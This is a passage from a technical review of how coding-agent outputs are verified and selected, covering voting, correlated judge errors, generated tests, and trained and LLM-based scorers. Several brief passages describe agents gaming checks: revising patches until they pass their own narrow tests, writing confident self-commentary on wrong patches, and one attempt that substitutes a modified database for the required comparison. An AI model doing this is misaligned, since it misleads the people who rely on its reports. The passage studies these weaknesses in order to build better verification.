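How often this happens in practice is less clear. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, first analyse a case without any decline, where quality and score both follow normal distributions with correlation ρ. The expected quality of the winner, in standard deviations above the average, is then ρ times the expected maximum of N scores, or roughly

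ρ · √(2 ln N).

With ρ at 0.5, a scorer needs about 30 candidates to match a perfect scorer with four. Selection gets less efficient as the scorer gets worse, but adding candidates never makes the result worse.

Choosing from more candidates makes the chosen one worse only if the scorer's errors are concentrated among its highest scores. Reddy and Karmakar produced such a decline in a toy experiment. The candidate programs were short sequences of arithmetic operations, and a program's true quality was the share of eight test cases it passed. The scorer was a simple statistical model that used only information about which operations a program contained. When it chose the best of N programs, the average quality of its choices rose until N was about 512, then fell to 0.10 at 2,048, while selection by running the test cases reached 0.83. In a replication with far more possible programs, quality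 did not decline at the sizes tested. It levelled off from N = 256 with a weak scorer and was still rising at 4,096 with a stronger one.

Reddy and Karmakar also tried this with real language models. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 32 to 48 solutions to each problem from MBPP and HumanEval, and then Haiku and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated them without running the code. On a scale where 1 means choosing as well as the real tests, Haiku's score on MBPP fell from 0.84 with two candidates to 0.73 with 32. Sonnet's fell from 0.86 to 0.82, a drop that was not statistically significant. These scores are relative to perfect selection, so the solve rate can rise even when they fall.

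Solutions can be overrated even when the agent that wrote them isn't trying to fool the judge. Among 32 ordinary solutions, the most overrated one scored 0.53 above its true quality on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Recalibrating the scores to match true quality on average doesn't help, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. A scorer can still choose well when its scores correlate weakly with true quality. Haiku's scores had a correlation of only 0.12, but using them to choose among 32 candidates achieved about 74% of the benefit of perfect selection.

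The same scorer can work well on one task and poorly on another. Weaver combines the scores of many weak verifiers. Its top-scored answer was correct on 86–93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% for answers selected by language-model judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its top-scored answer was correct only about 43% of the time, below the 46–49% reached with a single judge verdict per candidate. On SWE-bench Verified, with 16 candidates, choosing the patch that R2E-Gym scored highest solved 4.4 percentage points more issues than the best of three fixed thresholds. Iyengar's data therefore show no sign that the top scores were unreliable there, but 16 candidates are too few to rule out a decline with more.

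Coarse scores cause a different problem. When most candidates share the top score, choosing the highest is hardly different from choosing at random among them. Sunkaraneni and colleagues had a model judge each answer separately on GSM-Plus, a set of school mathematics problems. As the number of answers per problem grew from two to eight, the share of problems with a tie for the top score rose from 56% to 93%. With eight answers, choosing by score solved 63% of the problems, while comparing answers in pairs solved 76%.

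### Checking the same candidate again

A system can also use compute to check the same patch several times and take a majority vote. This reduces random errors in the verifier's decisions, but not errors that the verifier makes consistently.

Iyengar models this by giving each candidate its own probability q that a single verdict accepts it. A majority of nine verdicts accepts a candidate 73% of the time if q is 60%, but only 27% of the time if q is 40%. Repetition makes the more likely outcome for each candidate even more likely, so a wrong patch that the verifier accepts more than half of the time becomes more likely to get through.

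Let T_k and F_k be the true-accept and false-accept rates for a majority of k verdicts, with k odd. Since the precision ceiling depends on the ratio of the two rates, k verdicts lower it compared with one if and only if

F_k/F_1 > T_k/T_1.

In words, the ceiling falls when majority voting increases wrong acceptances by a larger factor than right ones.

In one of Iyengar's examples, 60% of wrong answers each have a 75% chance of being accepted on any verdict, and the rest have a 5% chance. A single verdict therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers on average, while a majority vote over a very large number of verdicts accepts 60%. If the verifier always accepts 90% of correct answers and always rejects the other 10%, repetition leaves t at 90%, and with p at 40%, the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. If every correct answer instead has a 60% chance of acceptance on each verdict, repetition raises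 t from 60% to 100%, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%, even though the verifier also accepts more wrong answers.

Iyengar compared a single verdict with the majority of nine verdicts on answers from Llama 3.1 70B. Each verdict came from one of eight language-model judges, drawn at random.

| Effect of nine verdicts instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | 5% higher | 25% lower |
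| Acceptance of correct answers | 3% higher | 7% higher |
| Precision ceiling on individual problems | fell on 61% | rose on 86% |
| Average precision ceiling | unchanged at 72% | from 57% to 64% |
| Success with 4 to 64 candidates | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so asking more judges mostly repeated the same mistakes. The extra verdicts did little harm, but on average they were close to useless and mainly wasted compute. On GPQA, the judges' mistakes on wrong answers were less consistent, and voting removed many of them.

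Even on GPQA, the gain with 64 candidates was about half the ten points predicted from the judges' average acceptance rates, because the judges' accuracy varied with the difficulty of the question. Iyengar uses the formula in a budget planner, so the planner has to estimate the verifier's behaviour for each problem.

### Can repeated comparisons make a weak verifier strong?

Sunkaraneni and colleagues are more optimistic about repetition. In their model, critics judge each candidate separately, and a comparator then looks at the survivors in pairs. The system submits the candidate that wins the most pairs, each decided by majority vote. They prove that the chance of failure is at most

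P(no correct candidate) + N² · (1 − β)^m · e^(−2rσ²).

Here the critic is called m times per candidate, and each call rejects a wrong candidate with probability at least β. Each pair is compared r times, and each comparison ranks a correct candidate above a wrong one with probability at least ½ + σ, where σ is the comparator's edge over a coin toss.

The proof works with one correct and one wrong candidate at a time. The wrong one survives all the critics with probability at most (1 − β)^m. If it survives, its chance of winning the majority is at most e^(−2rσ²), by a standard inequality for independent votes. There are at most N² such pairs, so the bound includes a factor of N². If every surviving correct candidate beats every surviving wrong one, the overall winner must be correct.

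The last term shrinks exponentially with the number of checks, so in theory even a weak preference can produce a reliable choice. A comparator that is right 60% of the time on a pair is right about 85% of the time after 25 independent votes and 98% after 101. But with this comparator, eight candidates and no critics, guaranteeing a selection error below 5% takes about 360 votes per pair. That falls to 23 with an edge of 0.40, which Sunkaraneni and colleagues measured on the harder MATH problems. The bound is conservative, so real systems may need fewer votes.

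The basic version also assumes that critics never reject a correct candidate. If each call rejects one with probability γ, the bound grows by mγ. More critic calls then remove more wrong patches but are also more likely to remove the last correct one.

This result and Iyengar's are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. The bound requires votes on a given pair to be independent and the edge to be positive on every pair of a correct and a wrong candidate, not just on average. Suppose a comparator is right 70% of the time on four fifths of the pairs and 20% of the time on the rest. Its average accuracy is 60%, but more votes will never raise it above 80%, because on the remaining fifth they make the wrong candidate more likely to win. Across all pairs, the votes have correlated errors.

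Studies of judge panels suggest that such shared errors are common. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to classify how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.2 independent votes. Under the same formula, even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 2.6.

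The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. A simulation of independent judges with the same error rates predicted about 94% for the majority. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli found that differences in item difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, explained only 7% of the majority's shortfall.

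Stronger judges do not necessarily make more independent mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses, which is closer to what a patch comparator does. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, and each was right 91–93% of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, so the three together provided only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

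Adding less similar judges helped somewhat. Errors by frontier models had a correlation of only 0.07 with errors by smaller open-weight models. Adding five of the smaller models to a panel of six frontier models made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9, and raised the share of correct majority decisions from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of just the three frontier models above still did better, at 93.3%, so the panel equivalent to the most independent judges is not always the most accurate. On a second benchmark, the mixed panel beat those three by 71.3% to 68.0%.

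Neither panel study used software patches or measured repeated votes from a single comparator. Repeated calls to the same model probably share at least as many errors as calls to different models, since the model and its training are identical. Hossain and colleagues found correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in their random training seed, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

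Sunkaraneni and colleagues also found a task on which using the comparator was worse than taking the first candidate. In CommonGen, a model must write text that includes a given set of concepts. The first candidate succeeded 80.5% of the time, but selection by critics and comparisons lowered this to 73.0%. The comparator evidently selected for qualities other than the required one, and more votes would only reinforce that bias. On software repair, their comparator improved selection, but raising the number of votes per pair from three to fifteen didn't improve it further.

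## How well do tests separate correct patches from wrong ones?

Execution-based verifiers must rely on tests already in the repository and new ones that a model writes. Many wrong patches pass these tests, and many correct ones fail. The tests still improve the selection of patches, especially when the new tests come from several runs.

### Choosing a patch step by step

*Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) describes the usual procedure. The system runs the existing regression tests on every candidate patch and keeps the patches with the fewest failures. It then runs reproduction tests on the remaining patches and selects those that make a failing test pass. If none do, the system falls back on the regression results.

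The system looks for the fewest regression failures rather than requiring none, because a correct fix may change behaviour that an old test expects. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) points out that the system also lacks information about which existing tests should still pass after the fix. Irrelevant regression tests can give a wrong patch fewer failures than a correct one, so it helps to run only those related to the issue.

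A model writes the reproduction tests from the issue text and the original code. It can run each test on the original code first, because a test that passes there hasn't triggered the bug. (Some systems repeat this check for every patch, by running the test with the patch applied and again with it reverted.)

In this invented example, the system has four candidates and ten reproduction tests.

| Patch | Regression failures | Reproduction tests passed | Lines changed |
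|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| D | 5 | 10 | 3 |

Patch D passes every reproduction test, but the system drops it for breaking more of the existing tests. Patch A then loses to B and C, which tie. Many systems break ties in favour of the shorter patch, so they would submit C.

Rules for choosing among patches can unintentionally penalize those that include tests. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (2026) describes an agent that sometimes includes a new test in its patch. Its original selector grouped identical patches and chose from the largest group. Test code varies more than the fix itself, so patches with tests ended up in small groups and were not chosen. The selector's preference for shorter code also counted against them. The revised selector groups patches by the fix alone and then prefers those that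 include a test.

### R2E-Gym's tests and trained scorer

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared tests with a trained scorer and then combined the two. Its repair agent, a fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, made 26 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Verified.

The test-writing agent is the same base model, fine-tuned on 2,203 trajectories of Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing tests. It explores the repository, reads existing tests, runs its own drafts and produces a script of ten tests that cover different inputs and edge cases. A patch scores one point for each generated test it passes, but scores zero if another candidate does better on the regression tests.

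The execution-free scorer is a 14-billion-parameter model that reads the issue, the trajectory and the patch, and predicts YES or NO. Jain and colleagues trained it on 5,700 trajectories, half of them successful. The score is

P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)),

where P is the probability the model gives each answer.

The hybrid verifier keeps only the *n* candidates that the scorer rates highest, applies the regression filter to them, and adds each candidate's test score to its scorer value. Test scores are whole numbers and scorer values lie between 0 and 1, so in practice the test score determines the ranking and the scorer value only breaks ties. The table shows the share of issues each method solved.

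| Method | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 34.4% |
| Scorer, reading only the patch | 37.6% |
| Scorer, reading patch and trajectory | 42.8% |
| Tests (regression and generated) | 43.7% |
| Hybrid, regression tests only | 47.4% |
| Hybrid, with tests from Agentless | 48.8% |
| Hybrid, without the top-*n* limit | 49.8% |
| Full hybrid | 51.0% |
| Perfect selection (coverage) | 64.4% |

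Every row except the first uses the 26 candidates. The last row shows the pass@26 rate, and the rows in between show Best@26 rates. Agentless is an earlier repair system that follows a fixed sequence of steps and writes its tests without exploring the repository.

Tests and the scorer each pick a correct patch for about two thirds of the issues that have one. Combining them raises this to 79%, so they evidently make different mistakes. Tests show what the code does but often leave several patches tied. The scorer rarely produces ties, but it relies heavily on the agent's comments about its own work, which can sound just as confident when the patch is wrong.

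More than half of the hybrid's gain over the scorer came from existing regression tests. The model-generated tests added another 3.6 points.

Jain and colleagues also compared adding test-writing runs with adding repair runs. Going from 16 repair runs to 21 raised the hybrid's solve rate from 47.6% to 48.4%. Adding five test-writing runs instead raised it to 49.3%, and a test-writing run usually takes much less compute. This favours checking, but the two options differ by only four or five issues, and the comparison used one model that already had 16 candidates per issue.

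### Tests that don't distinguish patches, and tests that mislead

Jain and colleagues measured two faults in generated tests. The more common one is that a test doesn't distinguish the correct candidates from the wrong ones. They count a test as distinguishing if

max over wrong patches of Pass(p, t) ≠ max over correct patches of Pass(p, t),

where Pass(p, t) is 1 if patch p passes test t and 0 otherwise. Normally this means that at least one correct patch passes and every wrong one fails. On most issues, fewer than 20% of the tests met this standard. Many tests passed on the original code and so never reproduced the bug, while many others failed even on the human fix, mainly because the tests themselves contained errors.

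The standard is strict enough that a test doesn't meet it even if it passes every correct patch and rejects nine of ten wrong ones. The standard also becomes harder to meet as the number of candidates grows, because a single wrong patch that passes is enough to disqualify the test.

The other, rarer but more damaging fault is the "toxic" test, which passes at least one wrong patch and fails every correct one, so it raises wrong patches in the ranking relative to correct ones. Most issues had few or no toxic tests, but on a small share of issues they made up as much as 10% of the tests. The hybrid's top-*n* limit probably helps because it removes some of the wrong patches that toxic tests would favour.

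Newer models write better tests, but those tests still reject many correct patches. For *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 27,749 correct and 54,830 wrong patches for 619 tasks in ten programming languages. Each of twelve coding-agent configurations wrote a test suite for every task. The researchers ran each suite on all the patches for its task and accepted a patch only if it passed the whole suite. The last column shows the true-accept rate divided by the false-accept rate, which determines the precision ceiling.

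| Model that wrote the tests | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches rejected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.2% | 88.6% | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.8% | 85.9% | 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.5% | 74.1% | 3.0 |

(The ratios treat every wrong patch that wasn't rejected as accepted. Some runs ended without a clear result, so the true ratios may be a little higher.)

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests were the best at rejecting wrong patches, but they also rejected half of the correct ones. Which suite is most useful depends on the number of candidates. Suppose each candidate has a 40% chance of being correct and the agent picks at random among the patches that the tests accept. The formula for this case gives the best results with Opus 4.8's lenient tests for up to three candidates, and with Opus 5's tests for four or more. However many candidates there are, the chance of picking a correct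 patch is at most 66% with Opus 4.8's tests and 76% with Opus 5's. These estimates are rough because the formula assumes independent mistakes and the rates are averages over tasks.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest share of test suites that reproduced the bug and judged every patch correctly, at only 9.2%. This low figure matters less for selection, because the average task had 45 correct and 89 wrong patches, and a selector can succeed without judging all of them correctly. Lu and colleagues had also made the benchmark harder by removing tasks on which every model in a trial group could easily reproduce the bug.

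In one of their examples, a single test led to both kinds of mistake. The web server Caddy failed to start when a global setting listed more than one network address. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a test that failed on the original code and passed on the human fix, as a reproduction test should. But the test didn't check the order of the addresses, as the official tests do, so it accepted a wrong patch. It also required an error when the setting was empty, which the official tests don't, so it rejected a correct patch.

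The issue text mentioned neither behaviour, so some of this disagreement is due as much to the official tests as to the generated one. Across all patches for this task, the generated test accepted 49% of the correct ones and rejected 66% of the wrong ones. That a test reproduces the reported bug is therefore only weak evidence that it can separate correct patches from wrong ones.

### When the test and the patch share a mistake

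An agent that misreads an issue can repeat its mistake in the test it writes. If it takes "sort by date" to mean oldest first when the user wants newest first, its patch will sort oldest first and its test will expect that order, so the wrong patch will pass.

A test can also be too narrow. Ahmed and colleagues describe a Django issue in which the admin site displayed JSON data as a Python dictionary, with single quotes instead of double ones. The generated test checked only the one example given in the issue, and an agent revised its patch until it passed. The hidden tests also included a value that can't be converted to JSON and should still appear as Python text, but the revised patch displayed an empty-value placeholder.

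To see how often this happens, Ahmed and colleagues ran patches from Agentless against tests from a separate test generator, using the same language model for both. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50 of the 229 patches that passed the generated tests failed the benchmark's tests (21.8%). With GPT-4o, 33.0% of the patches that passed the generated tests failed the benchmark's.

A test is weaker evidence that a patch is correct when the model has used that test to revise the patch. For the 220 issues where Claude's patch had failed the generated test, the model could revise the patch or the test for up to 15 rounds. This led 22 more patches to pass, but 14 of them still failed the hidden tests, and the overall share of wrong patches among those that passed rose to 25.5%. After subtracting issues that were already solved and two that the revisions broke, the process solved only five more issues.

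*Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) found a similar problem in SWE-agent, which decides how to test its own work. Between 17% and 26% of its patches passed the agent's own reproduction test but failed the benchmark's tests, compared with 4–5% for Agentless. These are percentages of all patches, while Ahmed and colleagues counted only patches that passed the generated test, so the two papers' figures aren't directly comparable.

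An agent's decision to test its work is also a poor indicator of whether its patch is correct. In *EGSS*, Mao, Lei and colleagues (2026) examined 500 attempts by an agent built on Kimi-K2-Instruct, an open-weight model. In 440 of them, the agent wrote tests, ran them and revised its patch, but 157 of those patches (35.7%) were still wrong. That is close to the model's overall failure rate of 36.8% for single attempts.

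### Sharing tests between runs

Tests from other runs can expose a run's misreading of the issue if those runs interpreted it differently. Ehrlich and colleagues' CodeMonkeys, from January 2025, was an early system built around this idea. In each of its ten runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet first drafted a test script and ran it on the original code until the script reported the bug. It then revised the script while writing the edit, which matters because a script developed only on broken code may report an error no matter what the patch does. Each stage could take up to eight rounds.

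With the runs complete, Ehrlich and colleagues compared several ways of choosing from the same candidates.

| Selection method | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.8% |
| A model reads all ten patches and chooses | 52.0% |
| The patch that passes the most test scripts | 53.0% |
| A model chooses among the three patches that pass the most | 55.6% |
| As above, but the model can write and run new tests | 57.4% |
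| Perfect selection (coverage) | 69.8% |

CodeMonkeys uses the last method before perfect selection. If the existing scripts don't separate the top three patches, the model writes a new test to find where they differ, runs it on all three and on the original code, and then chooses a patch or tries another test. Combining tests with model judgment again worked better than either alone. CodeMonkeys didn't use the repositories' own regression tests, which might have improved the result.

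Model calls for the whole benchmark cost $2,292, of which 59.6% went to writing edits, 19.2% to drafting tests, and only 5.8% ($132) to the final selection stage. Using that stage solved 22 more issues than counting passed scripts, at about $6 per additional issue. The whole system cost about $8 per solved issue, so the final selection stage was good value once the candidates and test scripts existed.

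Bahrami and colleagues' Kozuchi Agent also runs every set of tests on every patch, but without a model to make the final choice. Each of its eight runs produces a patch, some tests meant to reveal the bug and some regression tests. The score for patch i is

score(i) = average over runs j of (0.3 × B_ij + 0.7 × R_ij),

where B_ij is the share of run j's bug-revealing tests that patch i passes, and R_ij is the same for run j's regression tests. Bahrami and colleagues give more weight to regression tests because they consider broken features costlier after a merge and agent-written bug tests less reliable. The exact weights hardly matter, since seven nearby pairs changed the outcome on at most five of the 500 issues.

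The paper's ablation compares this rule with simpler ones. The last column covers only the 174 issues that some but not all runs solved, because the choice of patch matters only for those.

| Selection method | Issues solved (of 500) | Correct choice on the 174 mixed issues |
|---|---|---|
| Average single run | 338.6 | 60% |
| Each patch scored on its own run's tests (estimated) | 346 | 64% |
| First candidate in size order | 362 | 74% |
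| Each patch scored on every run's tests | 376 | 82% |
| Perfect selection | 408 | 100% |

Scoring each patch on the tests its own agent wrote is barely better than picking a patch at random. Each agent revises its patch in response to its own tests, so most patches, right or wrong, probably do well on them. The scores also come from different tests, so a patch has an advantage if its agent wrote easy ones. Cross-applied tests avoid both problems because every patch is scored on the same tests, most of which other agents wrote.

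In the ablation, choosing the shortest patch without using test results solved about 23 more issues than an average run, and adding cross-applied tests solved another 14. The full method still relied on size for 304 issues, where at least two different patches tied for the best score and the system took the shortest. At least 70 of those ties were on issues that some or all of the runs failed to solve, so the tests often couldn't separate patches where the choice could matter. Cross-testing can also fail when most runs misread the issue in the same way, because their tests will then favour the wrong patch.

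In *EGSS*, one agent writes a single test suite for all the patches, combining the debugging steps from every trajectory with the repository's tests and new edge cases. Another agent runs the suite on every patch and discards patches with a low pass rate. Three language models then vote on the rest. Mao and colleagues compared this with a method in which an agent judges each patch and several selectors vote. They used two models, two ways of generating candidates, and four, six or eight candidates per issue. *EGSS* did better in all twelve comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.6 percentage points.

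Runs can also exchange test results before they finish. In Salesforce's *TEX*, four agents each write a test and a patch, the system runs every patch against every test, and the agents see the results before another round. This exchange improved the patches and raised the success rate of a randomly chosen test by more than 6%. Using the patches to vote on the tests added about 3%. But because the agents have revised their patches in response to each other's tests, those tests no longer provide independent evidence for selecting a patch.

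### Training models to write tests that reject wrong patches

Mohsin and colleagues tried to improve the tests with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good attempts so that similar behaviour becomes more likely. For each training issue, the model writes a patch and a test. The system then makes faulty variants of the patch, for example by changing a boundary, a value or a logical condition. Some variants come from fixed rules and others from a separate language model. The system runs the test on these variants and on patches from other attempts at the same issue. The issue's official tests, which the model never sees, confirm which of these programs are wrong.

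The reward for the test has three parts:

- the share of the wrong programs it detects
- a bonus of 0.5 if it detects all of them
- a penalty of 0.5 if it accepts the model's own patch when that is wrong, or 0.25 if it rejects the patch when it is right.

A wrong program counts as detected only if it fails an assertion, a line of test code that specifies the expected result. A crash earns no reward, so the model can't collect rewards with a broken test. If several assertions catch the same program, they share the credit, which encourages the model to check different things. Solving the issue is worth more than all the other rewards combined.

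Mohsin and colleagues started from a model they had trained to imitate selected trajectories, and tested both versions on 270 issues not used in training.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patches accepted | 72% | 80% |
| Wrong patches accepted | 27% | 12.6% |
| Precision (accepted patches that are correct) | 26.8% | 41.7% |
| Assertions in the median test | 0 | 11 |

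Before this stage, a typical test ran code but didn't check the result. Rewarding the model only for correct patches raised precision to just 28.5%, so most of the improvement came from rewarding it for its tests.

The precision of 41.7% is low partly because few of the patches in the trial were correct. The acceptance rates imply that only about a tenth were. If 40% had been correct, the same rates would have given a precision of about 64% before training and 81% after. The ratio of the acceptance rate for correct patches to the rate for wrong ones is a better measure of the improvement, and it rose from 2.7 to 6.3.

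Better tests also led to more solved issues. When Mohsin and colleagues kept the original repair model but replaced its verifier with the trained one, the solve rate rose from 31.9% to 36.5%.

Lu and colleagues used a simpler method, training a model to imitate examples selected by how well their tests separated correct patches from wrong ones. After they scaled up this training data, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote tests that classified every patch correctly on roughly three times as many tasks, and it also became better at repair.

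The main weakness of training on artificial faults is that they look different from real mistakes. Tests written by Mohsin and colleagues' trained model rejected 91% of faulty variants made with rules familiar from training, but only 74% of wrong patches that independent systems wrote while trying to fix the issue. The tests also rejected 22% of correct alternative patches. In a separate experiment, penalising individual assertions for rejecting correct patches reduced this rate to 16%.

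## How well can a patch be judged without running it?

Running tests requires installing the project and all its dependencies, which can be slow or difficult. Even then, several patches often tie on the tests. Execution-free verifiers instead read the patches and the trajectories that produced them, or compare the candidates, but they have no direct evidence of what the code does.

### Scorers trained on past attempts

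Later verifiers followed the pattern of the one Pan and colleagues trained on SWE-Gym, their collection of software tasks. To build it, they fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,636 trajectories, half of them successful. The model's score is the probability of YES relative to NO, as in R2E-Gym's later scorer.

Some of the training trajectories came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the rest came from the agent whose patches the scorer would judge. A scorer trained only on the GPT-4o and Claude trajectories levelled off at about 22% of issues solved, barely above the 20.6% the agent solved in a single run. A scorer trained on both groups reached 27% with eight candidates. A scorer seems to need examples of the mistakes made by the agent it judges.

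Wang (2025), in *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*, describes a critic model that scores every step of an attempt by OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. In training, the target for the last step is 1 if the patch passes all the tests and 0 if it doesn't. The target for each earlier step is 0.99 times that of the next, so a step 50 actions before the end of a successful run has a target of about 0.61. Using the critic to choose among five attempts raised the solve rate on SWE-bench Verified from 60.6% to 66.4%.

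Scores for single steps could also guide an agent while it works. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) uses a trained model to rate proposed actions before the agent carries them out. *LatentSift* (2026) judges an attempt from numerical states inside the agent's own model, so no second model has to read the trajectory.

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained their scorer on about 100,000 trajectories, nearly forty times as many as Pan and colleagues used. The scorer reads the trajectory and the patch, and its score is again the relative probability of YES. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified issues solved when each verifier chose among 32 candidates from one of two Qwen models.

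| Verifier | What it relies on | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (single run) | – | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| Agentless | tests | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| SWE-Gym | trained scorer | 51.2% | 65.4% |
| DeepSWE | tests | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| DeepSWE | trained scorer | 53.2% | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM | trained scorer | 62.0% | 74.6% |

With the stronger Max model, three of the four older verifiers did slightly worse than a random pick, so using them wasted the compute for 31 extra attempts. SWE-RM gained 7.6 points from the same candidates. However, the table lists DeepSWE's tests and scorer separately, and combining the two kinds of verifier worked much better in R2E-Gym.

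Part of SWE-RM's advantage is that it can read long trajectories. When Shum and colleagues limited their scorer to 32,000 tokens, the same limit as the SWE-Gym scorer, only 12.5% of the trajectories fitted and the solve rate for selected patches was 67.4%. With a limit of 256,000 tokens, all of them fitted and the rate was 74.4%. A trajectory that doesn't fit gets no score, so the system can't choose its patch even if the patch is correct.

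The amount of training data matters too. As the number of candidates rose to 32, the solve rate generally rose with scorers trained on more than 20,000 trajectories, but sometimes fell with scorers trained on fewer than 5,000. This over-optimisation appeared with only a few dozen candidates. Shum and colleagues give the usual explanation, that a larger pool contains more trajectories unlike the training data.

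Trained scorers also depend on what the agent recorded. *Dockerless* (2026) points out that earlier trained scorers can't inspect the repository while scoring. If the agent never opened the file with the real defect, the scorer won't see that file either.

### Ranking, discrimination and calibration

Shum and colleagues argue that the solve rate after selection is an incomplete measure of a scorer. They compare two scorers, A and B, that raised the solve rate by 4.7 and 4.5 points. When they used A's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, the agent improved steadily, but with B's scores, training became unstable and eventually collapsed.

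They attribute this to two other properties. Discrimination is how well a scorer separates correct trajectories from wrong ones in general. They measure it by the AUC, the probability that a random correct trajectory scores higher than a random wrong one. Calibration is how well the scores match actual success rates, so that about 70% of the trajectories with a score of 0.7 are correct. To measure it, they sort the trajectories into ten bins by score and calculate the expected calibration error,

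ECE = sum over bins of (share of trajectories in the bin) × |success rate − average score|.

Selection depends only on which candidate scores highest, but reinforcement learning uses every trajectory's score as a reward. A high score therefore reinforces a bad attempt even if a better one scores higher. A's AUC was 0.095 above B's, and its calibration error was about a third as large. Shum and colleagues trained A and B on different data, so the comparison doesn't show whether AUC or calibration made the difference.

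The argument concerns training, and neither calibration nor a high AUC guarantees good selection. Suppose that half the issues are easy, with 80% of candidates correct, and half are hard, with 10% correct. A scorer that gives every patch for an easy issue 0.8 and every patch for a hard one 0.1 is perfectly calibrated and has an AUC of 0.85. But it gives all patches for the same issue the same score, so choosing between them by score is no better than choosing at random. In the experiment with Qwen3-Coder-Flash, the SWE-Gym scorer had an AUC of 0.776 and SWE-RM one of 0.783, yet their solve rates differed by almost 11 points.

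Calibration is useful at test time when a system must decide whether its best patch is good enough to submit. A score of 0.9 is a good reason to stop if 90% of patches with that score are correct, but a poor one if only 60% are. A badly calibrated scorer can therefore rank existing patches well and still lead the system to waste compute generating unnecessary ones.

### General models as judges

A general language model can judge patches without special training. The simplest way is to ask it to score each patch, for example from 1 to 5, and submit the one with the highest score. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that on Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, such a judge gave both attempts in a pair the same score 27% of the time, so the scores couldn't be used to choose between them.

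Averaging several verdicts breaks some of these ties. The trained judge in *SWE-World* predicts a test report for each trajectory and then a pass or fail. The system repeats this several times and averages the verdicts, so eight verdicts, for example, allow nine different scores.

Kwok and colleagues get a finer score from a single verdict by using the probability of every possible mark. Suppose a judge gives one trajectory a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4, and another a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4. The most likely mark is 5 for both, but the average marks are 4.9 and 4.6. The full score is

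R = average over criteria and repetitions of [sum over marks g of p(g) × g],

where p(g) is the probability of mark g. The judge reads the task and two whole trajectories, and marks both on a 20-step scale. It does this separately for three criteria: whether the trajectory meets the requirements, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure. With eight repetitions for each criterion, comparing one pair takes 24 evaluations.

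In one example, a judge compared two attempts to speed up a slow database query. The correct attempt waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its output with the new query's. The wrong attempt gave up on that run, ran the original query on a modified copy of the database, and compared the new query's output with that result. In 100 evaluations, a judge using whole-number scores from 1 to 5 preferred the correct attempt 12 times and tied 88 times. With probabilities and the 20-step scale, the judge preferred the correct attempt 77 times and the wrong one 23 times. If ties had been broken by coin toss, the judge using whole-number scores would have chosen correctly about 56 times, so the improvement is from about 56 to 77.

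On a larger set of Terminal-Bench pairs, going from one evaluation to 16 raised the judge's accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. Further evaluations helped little, which Kwok and colleagues attribute to errors that the evaluations share.

For SWE-bench Verified, they used three candidates per issue, one each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model. The three agents solved 76.1% of the issues on average, coverage was 84.4%, and the selected patches solved 78.2%. The judge therefore recovered

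(78.2 − 76.1) / (84.4 − 76.1) = 2.1 / 8.3 ≈ 25%

of the gap between random choice and perfect selection. Opus alone solved 76.8%, so two more agents and all the judging added only seven issues out of 500, which might be chance. On Terminal-Bench V2, with five attempts by GPT-5.5, the same method raised the solve rate from 83.1% to 86.5% and recovered 38% of the gap.

A stronger judge would probably recover more, but users can't see the probabilities from some of the strongest models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write an analysis of each pair and then had Gemini read the analysis and assign the marks. With a single evaluation, this method was right on 80.1% of the Terminal-Bench pairs, compared with 74.7% for Gemini alone.

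### Marking patches separately or comparing them

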